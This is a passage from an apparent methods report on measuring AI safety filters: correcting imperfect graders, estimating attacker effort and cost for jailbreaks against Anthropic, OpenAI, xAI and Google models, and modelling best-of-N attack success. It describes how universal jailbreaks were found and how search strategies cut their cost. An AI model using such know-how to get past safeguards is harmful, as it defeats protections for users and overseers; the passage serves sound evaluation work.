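Everything so far assumes that graders are right. Suppose a grader examines outputs that the filter accepted and marks a share $q$ of them as failures. The grader's sensitivity, $\mathrm{Se}$, is the chance that it marks a real failure, and its specificity, $\mathrm{Sp}$, is the chance that it passes a good output. The marked outputs are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

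$$q=p\,\mathrm{Se}+(1-p)(1-\mathrm{Sp})$$

Solving for the real failure rate gives

$$p=\frac{q+\mathrm{Sp}-1}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, introduced in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The table applies it to a grader who marks 0.03% of outputs and has 90% sensitivity.

| Specificity | False alarms per 10,000 good outputs | Corrected failure rate |
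|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.033% |
| 99.99% | 1 | 0.022% |
| 99.98% | 2 | 0.011% |
| 99.97% | 3 | 0 |

Lowering the specificity from 99.99% to 99.98% halves the estimated rate, and lowering it to 99.97% reduces it to zero. Below 99.97% the formula gives a negative rate, so either the specificity is wrong or the sample is unrepresentative. By the sample-size formula above, distinguishing a specificity of 99.98% from 99.99% would take about 235,000 good outputs per estimate, each with a label more trustworthy than the grader's own.

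Sensitivity matters much less in this calculation. With a specificity of 99.99%, lowering sensitivity from 90% to 80% raises the corrected rate only from 0.022% to 0.025%. Dobi and colleagues reach the same conclusion about rare violations. If 0.1% of views contain a violation and the false alarm rate is also 0.1%, roughly half of the detected violations are false alarms. They apply the correction once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

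Removing false alarms is usually easier than correcting for them. Because failures are rare, experts can recheck every output the grader marks as a failure. If it marks 0.03% of a million outputs, they need to recheck only 300. This brings the specificity of the final labels close to 100%. Redwood's researchers did something similar when they read every miss themselves.

Rechecking the outputs that the grader marked as failures doesn't find the failures it passed. A clean test with an imperfect grader therefore supports a weaker bound, $3/(\mathrm{Se}\times n)$, where Se is the grader's sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 90%, 3 million clean trials give a bound of 1.1 in a million instead of 1. The correction is this small only if the grader also catches 90% of the failures that get past the filter, which are probably harder to recognise than average. A language model grader trained similarly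 to the filter may miss the same outputs. If it recognised only 30% of the filter's misses, the real failure rate would be more than three times the measured one. Testers should measure sensitivity on failures that the filter has missed, including any from red-teaming, and treat a figure from obvious failures as optimistic.

### Correcting a language-model judge

Language-model judges are attractive because human labels are expensive. Dobi and colleagues report that their judge cut labelling costs more than tenfold compared with human review, at similar quality. Most recent methods for correcting a judge combine its verdicts on a large set of outputs with a smaller calibration set that both people and the judge have labelled.

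Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start from the Rogan–Gladen correction and add an interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge. If the judge has rated $n$ outputs and the calibration set holds $m_0$ good outputs and $m_1$ failures, the variance is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)\approx\frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n}+(1-p)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{Sp}(1-\mathrm{Sp})}{m_0}+p^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{Se}(1-\mathrm{Se})}{m_1}}{(\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)^2}$$

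Collecting more verdicts from the judge shrinks only the first term. In a simulated test of a judge that correctly classified 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, intervals computed from its raw verdicts almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals did so about 95% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also ask when using a judge is better than having people spend the same effort labelling a random sample. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they tested beat human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did. Their condition for a judge to be worth using is very hard to meet when failures are rare. At a sensitivity of 90%, the judge's false alarm rate must be less than about 0.7 times the failure rate, so measuring a failure rate of one in 10,000 would require a specificity above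 99.993%.

Prediction-powered inference takes the failure rate computed from the judge's verdicts and subtracts the average amount by which the judge overcounted failures on the calibration set, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. A tuned version, which gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative, reduces the variance further.

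For rare failures the improvement is modest. Suppose the failure rate is one in 10,000 and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 99.99% specificity. By Chen and colleagues' formulas, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the basic method would have about 10% more variance than ignoring the judge, and the tuned method would cut the variance by about 43%. The same judge is much more useful for choosing which outputs people should label. Using its verdicts to define the groups in a stratified sample would cut the variance about ninefold for the same number of human labels, although the judge would have to screen around 15 million outputs to support 100,000 labels.

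Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains unbiased when failures are more common in the calibration set than in the test set, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased in that situation unless the tester reweights the calibration set. This advantage matters because a calibration set for rare failures nearly always has to contain extra failures.

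Sometimes a developer only needs to show that a failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into one on how often the judge marks failures, then tightens it to allow for uncertainty about the judge. In the paper's main comparison, which used a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts, every practical method still did clearly worse than a test given the judge's exact error rates.

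At a failure rate of one in 10,000, a random set of 100 human labels would almost never contain a failure, so it couldn't be used to measure sensitivity. It would probably contain no false alarms either. Feng and colleagues' formula would then estimate the false alarm rate as zero, with zero uncertainty, which is far too confident. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration estimate. Their estimated false alarm rate would be about 1%, a hundred times the failure rate in question, which reflects how little we can learn from 100 labels.

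*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the judge's estimated error rates within a plausible range, which can introduce some bias but makes the failure-rate estimate more stable. This cut the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and a version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence cut it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. These reductions are worthwhile for failure rates of several percent. For a filter that misses one output in 10,000 or fewer, the judge should sort the outputs and people should decide which are failures.

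### Misleading samples and misleading rates

The binomial formulas assume independent outputs, and near-duplicates break this assumption. Suppose a tester builds 100,000 test prompts by filling names and ingredients into 1,000 templates. If the filter treats all versions of a template alike, the test contains only 1,000 independent trials, and a clean result supports a bound of 0.3%, not 0.003%. In general, groups of $c$ similar outputs whose results have a correlation of $\rho$ reduce the sample size to about

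$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(c-1)\rho}$$

Even a correlation of 0.5 would leave fewer than 2,000 effective trials here. Live traffic has a similar problem when a few users send many nearly identical requests. Sampling one exchange per user removes most of this dependence, but the measured failure rate is then an average over users rather than exchanges.

A correct measurement can become outdated as inputs drift after release. The recipe filter misses 1% of bad recipes, and 1% of all recipes are bad, so it fails on 10 per 100,000. If holiday baking triples the share of bad recipes, failures rise to 30 per 100,000 even though the filter still misses 1% of them. New kinds of requests could also raise the share it misses. Jones and colleagues point out that data from a beta test can bring an evaluation closer to real use but can't account for changes over time. To deal with this, Pinterest draws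 a new sample every day and keeps checking its language-model labeller, whose error rates can also drift.

When misses are rare, the result can depend on how borderline cases are counted. Redwood's four classifiers missed four different snippets between them, and the researchers considered only one of these clearly injurious. If only that snippet counts, the final classifier has no misses, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 per 100,000. If both of its official misses count, the upper bound is 7 per 100,000. Both readings are defensible, but a tester who chooses between them after seeing the results can pick the lower rate. Testers should set the rule for unclear cases beforehand, and reporting separate rates for clear and borderline failures would let readers decide which to use.

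Companies also sometimes quote production flag rates as if they were failure rates. The recipe filter rejects 2,970 of 100,000 exchanges, including 990 bad ones, and misses 10 bad ones. Another filter could have the same flag rate and catch the same number of bad recipes, but miss 4,010 because its traffic contains 5,000. Wei and colleagues raise this problem with social media platforms, which often publish the number of posts they remove. Removals could increase because of more hate speech, stricter enforcement or a change of policy.

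The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation without defining the term. Wei and colleagues argue for reporting precision, the share of removals that were justified, together with recall, the share of violations caught:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{violations removed}}{\text{total posts}\times\text{share of posts that are violations}}$$

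Recall is one minus the false negative rate, so it is 99% for the first recipe filter and about 20% for the second. Its denominator includes violations that nobody flagged, so the company can estimate recall only by sampling and grading the traffic that its filter let through.

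## Measuring the time and cost an attacker needs

Random sampling gives almost no information about how quickly a determined person could get a bad output past a filter. Attacker effort measures this directly, but the result can change tenfold depending on who the attackers are, what counts as a success and how unsuccessful searches are counted.

### Who attacks, and what counts as a find

A measurement of attacker effort applies to one kind of attacker with particular tools and access. Cunningham and colleagues recruited attackers through a bounty programme and paid them according to how many target questions they got answered, up to $25,000 or $35,000 depending on the campaign. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives times for the institute's own experts. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI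 had a program assemble attacks from 67 mostly public techniques. These attackers could need very different amounts of time to break the same filter.

Feedback also affects how much effort an attack takes. Redwood's contractors could see the classifier's score as they typed. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a filter for a week in February 2025, an automated grader told people whether each answer was detailed enough to count. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to try following the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and patch the weaknesses those users found. Both choices made the filter easier to break than it would be in a live product.

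That week's results also depend heavily on what counts as a successful attack. Anthropic counted 339 people who got at least one forbidden answer and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours in total. Four of them got detailed answers to all eight questions. Anthropic accepted one of the four methods as a universal jailbreak and considered another borderline.

| What counts as a find | Whose hours count | Hours per find |
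|---|---|---|
| All eight questions answered | People who got at least one answer | 925 |
| Universal or borderline | People who got at least one answer | 1,850 |
| Universal only | People who got at least one answer | 3,700 |
| Universal only | All 13,960 people who tried | Over 10,000 |

All four figures are defensible, so a company that picks one after the test can make its filter look ten times harder to break.

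Testers must also decide how good an answer has to be to count as a successful attack. Anthropic's grader compares each answer with a list of topics that an unguarded model covers. The grading instructions reproduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* set a minimum number of topics but also have the grader consider whether an incomplete answer makes significant progress. Overlap with a complete answer is only a rough guide to whether following the answer would work. A scale of severity would be more informative than a single pass mark. Business Standard's *Explained* describes a first attempt at such a scale, for cybersecurity safeguards, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

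### Five statistics that can disagree

Once testers have settled these choices, they can summarise the same attacks in several ways.

| Statistic | How to calculate it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time per find | All hours spent, divided by finds | Differences in skill between attackers |
| Time to first find | Time from the start of the test until anyone succeeds | The number of attackers |
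| Shortest time to a find | The quickest successful attacker's time | The number of finds |
| Finds per thousand queries | 1,000 × finds, divided by queries | Large numbers of trivial queries |
| Money per find | All spending, divided by finds | Wages, computing prices and tools |

Anthropic's 2025 filter lasted five days before anyone got all eight answers past it. If twice as many people had attacked it, the first success would probably have come in about half the time, even though the filter was no weaker.

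Headlines usually report the shortest time. The Engadget article *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes an AI agent that broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes, but the median was about 15 hours. The minimum is useful for judging the worst case, but it is a poor way to compare two systems unless both tests had the same number of successful attacks.

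### Counting searches that found nothing

Suppose the recipe company gives ten testers up to 20 hours each to get a bad recipe past its filter. Three succeed, after 4, 9 and 17 hours, and stop. The other seven work for all 20 hours and find nothing. The three successful testers took an average of 10 hours, but the company paid for 170 hours of work in total, or about 57 hours per success.

The seven unfinished searches are censored data, because the company knows only that each would have taken more than 20 hours. Leaving them out makes any filter look easier to break, and the error grows with the share of searches that fail. The standard way to include them starts by assuming that an attacker has the same chance of success in every hour. Let $\lambda$ be the number of finds per hour. The chance of finding nothing in $t$ hours is then $e^{-\lambda t}$. If attacker $i$ searches for $t_i$ hours,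 with $d_i=1$ for a success and $d_i=0$ otherwise, the likelihood of all the results together is

$$L(\lambda)=\prod_i \lambda^{d_i}e^{-\lambda t_i}=\lambda^k e^{-\lambda T}$$

where $k$ is the number of finds and $T$ is everyone's hours added together. The likelihood is highest at $\hat\lambda=k/T$, so the estimated mean time per find is $T/k$. Under this model, dividing total hours by finds is therefore the right way to use the unfinished searches as well as the finished ones.

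If nobody finds anything in $T$ hours, the rule of three also applies under this model, with hours in place of outputs, and the upper bound is about $3/T$ finds per hour. In an earlier bounty programme, 183 people spent over 3,000 hours on a prototype of Anthropic's filter without finding a universal jailbreak, which gives an upper bound of about one find per 1,000 hours. This is consistent with the later public test, which produced one find in 3,700 hours, because at that rate a 3,000-hour test would produce no finds 44% of the time.

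A single find leaves almost as much uncertainty as none. When one find is observed, the exact 95% interval for the expected number of finds is 0.025 to 5.6. Testing of the final filter in Cunningham and colleagues' study produced one high-risk find in 1,736 hours, so the mean time per find could be from about 310 to 69,000 hours.

Even if the mean time to a successful attack were known exactly, it would not be safe to assume that the evaluator would hold out that long. If the mean were 1,736 hours, one attacker would have a 2.3% chance of success in a 40-hour week. With a hundred attackers working separately, the chance that at least one succeeded that week would be 90%.

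### When the rate isn't constant

The constant-rate model treats all hours as interchangeable, so it makes no distinction between 300 people working 10 hours each and 30 people working 100 hours each. But some attacks take a long time to develop. The 183 people who attacked the prototype averaged about 16 hours each, while the finds against Anthropic's later filters typically took between 27 and 100 hours. Many short searches may therefore reveal little about what one person could do in a month.

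The network attacks in Engadget's report also fit the model poorly. With a constant rate and a median of 15 hours, the fastest of 12 attempts would take less than 2 hours on average, well under the 5.3 hours it actually took. An attack with many steps probably has a minimum length, however lucky the attacker is. The Weibull model allows for this by adding a shape parameter $\beta$ to the chance of still having found nothing:

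$$S(t)=e^{-(t/\eta)^\beta}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the time scale. A $\beta$ above 1 means success becomes more likely with each hour of work, as it would for attackers who learn. Setting $\beta=1$ gives the constant-rate model. Estimating $\beta$ takes many more finds than most tests produce.

An average across attackers of different skill levels can also hide how quickly experts succeed. Suppose one attacker in ten is an expert who needs 20 hours per find on average, while the others need 2,000. If everyone works the same number of hours, the group will average about 180 hours per find. That is nine times what an expert needs, and the expert is the attacker to worry about. Testers should report times separately for experienced and inexperienced attackers, even if that leaves few finds in each group.

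A survival curve, which plots the share of attackers who have found nothing by each hour, does not require assuming any particular rate. In the recipe company's test, 70% of testers had found nothing after 20 hours, so the median time is longer than that. The constant-rate model gives a median of 39 hours, but nobody searched long enough to check this estimate.

### Anthropic's four filters

Cunningham and colleagues compare four successive versions of Anthropic's filter. The first version judges prompts and answers separately. The second, the exchange classifier, reads each answer together with its prompt. The third, the two-stage version, adds a smaller classifier that screens traffic first. In the fourth, the first stage reads the protected model's internal activity instead. The intervals below use the exact method for counts, treating every query as an independent trial.

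| Filter | High-risk finds | Queries | Finds per million queries (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10 to 32) |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32) |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 21) |
| Final | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) |

The rates fall, as Anthropic hoped, but the intervals overlap almost completely. Consider the first improvement, in which the rate roughly halved. The two tests produced 15 finds between them, and the exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries. If the two filters were equally hard to break, each find would have a 24.5% chance of belonging to the exchange classifier. The chance that it would have two or fewer is

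$$\sum_{i=0}^{2}\binom{15}{i}(0.245)^i(0.755)^{15-i}\approx 0.25$$

A difference this large would therefore appear about a quarter of the time even if there were no real improvement. The data are compatible with anything from a twentyfold reduction in the rate to a doubling. To have an 80% chance of confirming a real halving of the rate, Anthropic would need about 65 finds in total, which would take around 2.4 million queries against each filter.

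The recipe company advertised that its filter had become twice as hard to break, but this claim also rests on small counts. If it tested for 60 hours each time, the number of successful attacks it found fell from 12 to 6. A drop at least that large would occur by chance 12% of the time if the filter were no harder to break.

The three newer filters together had 8 finds in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. The one-sided p-value for this difference is about 0.045, which is better evidence that reading prompts and answers together helps. It is still far from conclusive, because Anthropic changed the test for the last two filters. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers practice questions with their grading rubrics, and cut the reward for attacks that answered only some of the questions. The practice material should have led to more finds, but the lower rewards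 may have discouraged attackers from submitting partial ones. The filters also protected different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much in the first comparison.

### Why queries aren't independent trials

The calculations above treat the finds as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence. Attackers typically adjust each attempt to the filter's last response, so a find comes from a long series of related queries. Several finds may also come from one person or one idea. If the 13 finds against the oldest filter were six separate discoveries and seven variations on them, its rate would be 8.6 discoveries per million queries, practically the same as the exchange classifier's rate, and the apparent improvement would disappear.

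The number of queries also depends on how attackers work. The final filter received about 114 queries per logged hour, or one every 32 seconds, so many were presumably quick variations on earlier queries. If attackers start using scripts that send ten times as many queries for each idea, the number of finds per thousand queries will fall even if the filter is no better.

Cunningham and colleagues count queries only from users whose messages the filter refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who were using the free access for something else. This is reasonable, but a stricter filter pushes more users over the 5% line, which adds their queries to the total and lowers the measured rate. They still prefer this rate to discovery times because the amount of testing varied so much between filters, and it is probably the least bad of the available statistics.

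The discovery times are even harder to compare. The four finds against the oldest filter that answered all eight questions took an average of 27 hours. The exchange classifier had one such find, which took 100 hours. For the two-stage filter, the reported mean of 33 hours covers all five high-risk finds, none of which answered every question in comparable detail. The final filter's only find took 30 hours. These figures leave out failed searches and rely on attackers' own estimates.

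Cunningham and colleagues note that 30 hours is the longest minimum time among the four filters. When a filter has only one find, its minimum is that find's time. If a filter had 13 finds whose times averaged 30 hours and followed the constant-rate model, the quickest would take about 2.3 hours on average. The comparison therefore favours filters with fewer finds.

Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage filter in 569,000 queries. According to a footnote, experts outside the programme did find some, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The programme measured what its participants could do for the money on offer, and more capable attackers were already available.

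### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute gives the best-known evidence that filters are improving. Its experts attacked two leading systems, released six months apart, to get answers to dangerous questions about biology. The first took them about 10 minutes because they could still exploit a publicly known weakness. The second took over 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

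If each figure is for a single search, as the description suggests, the size of the increase is very uncertain. Under the constant-rate model, the 95% interval for a ratio of two single times runs from 1/39 of the observed ratio to 39 times it, so the real increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 1,600-fold. Experts' times probably vary less than that model assumes, and the public weakness no longer worked, which is itself a sign of progress. Even so, a second expert or a second attempt on each system would have made the estimate much more precise.

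The institute also reports that the gain was not general. Biology is one of the most heavily defended subjects, and the same model often took much less time to break on others. Some other recent systems still failed against basic public methods. Experts quickly broke open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because an attacker can switch off any separate filter. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

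The Decoder reports a similar, more recent result for GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model. The institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. The difference between this time and the seven hours needed for biology is a poor measure of progress over time, because the subjects differ.

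Expert hours also leave out the work that machines do. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprinted New York Times article, describes the institute's team using its own algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts. OpenAI measures the effort of automated searches mainly in computing time. It spent the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that is about $1 million. To estimate attacker effort per jailbreak, OpenAI would have to divide this total by the number of distinct jailbreaks the search found.

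### Putting a price on a find

Timm and colleagues made this calculation for four models in July 2026. They ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks against each model and counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five dangerous subjects. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an average of $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average of $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

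The average is useful for comparing models, but an attacker needs only one find. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what someone would spend before reaching the first. This imagined attacker tests each candidate on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the survivors on about 100. The expected cost is

$$\text{cost}=\bar c\,\bigl[8+\bar s\,(103-8)\bigr]\times\frac{V}{W}\times r$$

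where $\bar c$ is the price of one query, $\bar s$ is the share of candidates that survive the first test, $V$ is the number of candidates, and $W$ is the number expected to pass both tests. The factor $r$ raises the cost when the successful attacks resemble one another. For chemistry questions on Grok 4.5, this gives $102. An attacker who skipped the short test would spend $719. On Gemini 3.1 Pro's cybersecurity safeguards, the difference is $581 against $6,200, so a sensible search strategy alone can cut the price more than tenfold.

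The factor $r$ is questionable. Timm and colleagues reason that ten versions of one attack are harder to find than ten different attacks, but an attacker who draws candidates at random will hit one of the ten equally often in either case. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to remove ten similar attacks with one fix.

For a model in which they found no universal jailbreak, they apply the rule of three to the number of successful candidates and report a cost of more than $14,200. They describe this as the minimum an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence, if a universal jailbreak exists. More precisely, it is a lower bound on the average spending of attackers who draw at random from the same pool of techniques. A lucky attacker could spend much less, and so might one with other methods. Their program excluded any attack that adapts to the target's responses.

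GPT-5.5 shows how much this matters. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for it either, but the UK institute had found one in six hours of expert work, which would cost $3,000 even at $500 an hour. OpenAI had updated the safeguards between the two tests, so the teams may not have tested quite the same system. Still, one kind of attacker's failure to find a jailbreak is weak evidence that another kind would fail.

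Skill made a large difference even with the same techniques. An experienced red-teamer chose 500 combinations by hand, and 385 of them (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random combinations. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 1.8% to 46%. Timm and colleagues assume that the attacker already has their tools, so their prices exclude the cost of building them. However, their automated grader missed about 24% of the successes that people recognised, so some jailbreaks probably went uncounted, which would make the prices too high.

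### What an hour leaves out

Pay affects both who takes part and what they submit. At one find per 1,736 hours, a $35,000 bounty pays about $20 an hour. Skilled people who expected those odds could easily find better-paid work, so those who could break the filter fastest may never have tried. State-backed attackers or people with a strong grievance would have motives other than money.

Rewards for partial success encourage attackers to stop once they reach the pass mark, much as Redwood's contractors tended to submit examples with vague injuries. Anthropic's later bounties multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each answer that reached 75% of an unguarded model's detail, rather than the usual 50%. The change is sensible, but a 5% increase is a small incentive to keep working on a difficult answer.

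Attacks are also becoming cheaper. The UK institute spent five months building the simulated network in Engadget's report and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, at a median cost of $168. That figure doesn't apply to learned evaluators, because getting past one is a different task from breaking into a network. But the effort needed to get past a filter can also fall when a better model becomes available, even if the filter hasn't changed. Any measurement of attacker effort should therefore include the attacker's date and version. Developers can use the same models for defence. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks with its latest automated attackers.

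The largest omission is reuse. Finding a universal jailbreak may take weeks, but using it again takes minutes, and the person who found it can share it. If the first find costs $F$ and each use costs $u$, then $N$ uses cost an average of

$$\frac{F}{N}+u$$

At $50 an hour, 1,736 hours of searching would cost about $87,000, or less than $9 per use if the resulting attack were used 10,000 times. Attacker effort therefore measures the cost of the first failure and can greatly overstate the cost of later ones.

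The number of failures that follow depends on how quickly the developer notices and fixes the weakness. Suppose 100 people each attack the final filter for 40 hours a week, and finding a weakness takes an average of 1,736 hours of work. They would find about 2.3 weaknesses a week. If each one worked for two weeks before Anthropic fixed it, between four and five would be usable at any time, on average. Halving the time to a fix would reduce that number as much as doubling the hours needed to find each weakness.

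## Measuring the success rate of automated attacks

Skilled human attackers are expensive and each works differently, whereas a program can run one attack on hundreds of goals and repeat it on every new version of an evaluator. The program's success rate depends heavily on how testers count, and changing the counting method can move it from 20% to nearly 100% with no change in the system. The rate may therefore not be the easiest of the three measures to compare, even though the attack is easy to repeat.

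### What the rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate, much like a survival rate in a drug trial. Before comparing two rates, researchers have to specify what each one estimates. They need to define a criterion for success, a distribution of goals, the conditions of the attack (such as the attacker's access and resources) and an aggregation rule, which turns the results of many attempts into one verdict per goal. In practice, researchers approximate the criterion with a judge and the distribution with a list of prompts. Most of the paper's examples are attacks on chatbots, but anyone who tests a filter or a reward model has to make the same choices.

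The prompts in a benchmark can be a poor match for the goals they are meant to represent. One benchmark includes ten prompts about political activities that are meant to violate OpenAI's usage policy, and attacks using them succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the prompts with the policy and concluded that complying would clearly violate it for one prompt, arguably for seven, and not at all for two.

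The aggregation rule can matter even more. An earlier paper reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an established one. The new attack generated 392 responses per goal and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the established attack generated only one. Even if each response had only a 1% chance of success, 392 responses would include at least one success on 98% of goals.

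Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of that experiment, drawing 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under each of the model's sampling settings. The one-shot rate, the chance that a single response succeeds, stayed near 20% under almost every setting. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings made responses more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many prompts but gave a small chance to others that had almost never succeeded.

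Attacks can have the same success rate after one attempt but very different rates after many. If attacks always succeed on 20% of goals and never on the rest, the success rate is 20% after one attempt and still 20% after 49. If each attempt instead has an independent 20% chance of success on every goal, the expected rate is 20% after one attempt and 99.998% after 49.

Simply repeating prompts can achieve a success rate similar to that of a sophisticated attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified prompts to a small Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 attacks on that model, also scored by the best of about 50 attempts, the top attack reached 88% and most stayed below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different judges, but a new attack should at least have to beat plain repetition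 with the same number of attempts.

Researchers also use the label "Top-1" for different rules. Some count a goal as achieved if any of an attack's prompt templates works on it, while others report the success rate of the single best template. If ten templates each work on a different tenth of the goals, the first rule gives 100% and the second gives 10%.

### How a judge's mistakes add up

Many attacks use a judge to pick the best of many responses and then use the same judge to decide whether that response succeeded. Each additional response increases the chance of a false positive. If the judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless responses as successful attacks, and these errors are independent, it will mislabel at least one of 49 harmless responses 39% of the time, and at least one of 392 about 98% of the time.

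Testers can limit this by having one model pick the response and another score it. In Chouldechova and colleagues' experiment, using two models reduced the measured rate only modestly. But the two models had similar training, so they probably shared many mistakes, and a more independent pair might have reduced the rate more.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives more direct evidence of the problem. It reports human labels for 6,642 responses that an automated judge had marked as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them (22%), although the text swaps the percentages for agreement and disagreement. Attacks that sampled heavily, with up to 10,000 attempts per goal, benefited disproportionately from these false positives.

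The researchers also tested four other judges, which on average were only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. These were hard cases, because one judge had already marked every response in the test as a successful attack. Accuracy across all responses should be much higher, since most are plain refusals. To correct a success rate, the researchers multiply it by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that people confirm. This can change which attack looks most effective, but it doesn't account for successes the judge missed.

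A judge can also make different mistakes on different systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the true attack success rate is 50% on two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's errors are mostly missed successes on the first system and mostly failures counted as successes on the second. They also cite a published test in which an attack's measured success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one judge, but 64% and 36% with another. The correction for grader error used with random samples can help, but it requires separate error rates for each system and each attack.

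### How success grows with more attempts

Suppose each attempt on goal $i$ succeeds with probability $\theta_i$, independently of the others. The probability that all $N$ attempts fail is then $(1-\theta_i)^N$. If all goals were equally difficult, the share not yet achieved would shrink exponentially with $N$. When difficulty varies, the easy goals tend to be achieved first, so hard goals make up more of the remainder and each further attempt succeeds on a smaller fraction of it.

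Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of $\theta$ with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and its mean, $a/(a+b)$, is the one-shot success rate. A small $a$ means that many goals have chances close to zero. Averaging the survival probability over all goals gives

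$$1-\mathrm{ASR}(N)=\int_0^1(1-\theta)^N\,\frac{\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)}\,d\theta=\frac{B(a,b+N)}{B(a,b)}$$

The integral is easy because the factor $(1-\theta)^N$ just replaces $b$ with $b+N$. The normalising constant is $B(a,b)=\Gamma(a)\Gamma(b)/\Gamma(a+b)$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Substituting it gives

$$1-\mathrm{ASR}(N)=\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(b+N)}{\Gamma(a+b+N)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a}$$

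for large $N$. Ten times as many attempts therefore multiply the surviving share by $10^{-a}$, whatever the value of $b$.

With $a=0.5$ and $b=10$, the one-shot rate is $0.5/10.5$, or 4.8%. The table compares this mixture with goals that all have a 4.8% chance per attempt.

| Attempts per goal | Success rate, goals from Beta(0.5, 10) | Success rate, equally difficult goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
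| 10 | 30% | 39% |
| 100 | 70% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% | Practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 97% | Practically 100% |

Reaching a 99% attack success rate takes 95 attempts per goal if all goals are equally difficult, but about 97,500 with the mixture of difficulties. Assuming equal difficulty would therefore badly overstate how quickly an attacker can succeed on nearly every goal. Testing with a small budget understates what an attacker can achieve. A test with one attempt per goal would report a 4.8% success rate for a system that fails on most goals within 100 attempts.

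The recipe company's attack succeeded on 3% of goals on the first attempt and 42% within 50 attempts. A Beta distribution with $a\approx0.29$ and $b\approx9.4$ matches both numbers and predicts about 75% after 1,000 attempts. Two parameters can easily match two numbers, so the company would need results at other numbers of attempts to check how the success rate grows.

### Forecasting a large attack from a small one

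Feng, Liu and colleagues checked their forecasts on 159 harmful requests, using three attacks, two target models and two judges. They ran each attack 10,000 times per request, then used only 100 of those attempts to forecast the success rate at 1,000. Their preferred formula starts from the rate measured at the small budget $n$ and uses the fitted $a$ to extend it to a larger budget $N$:

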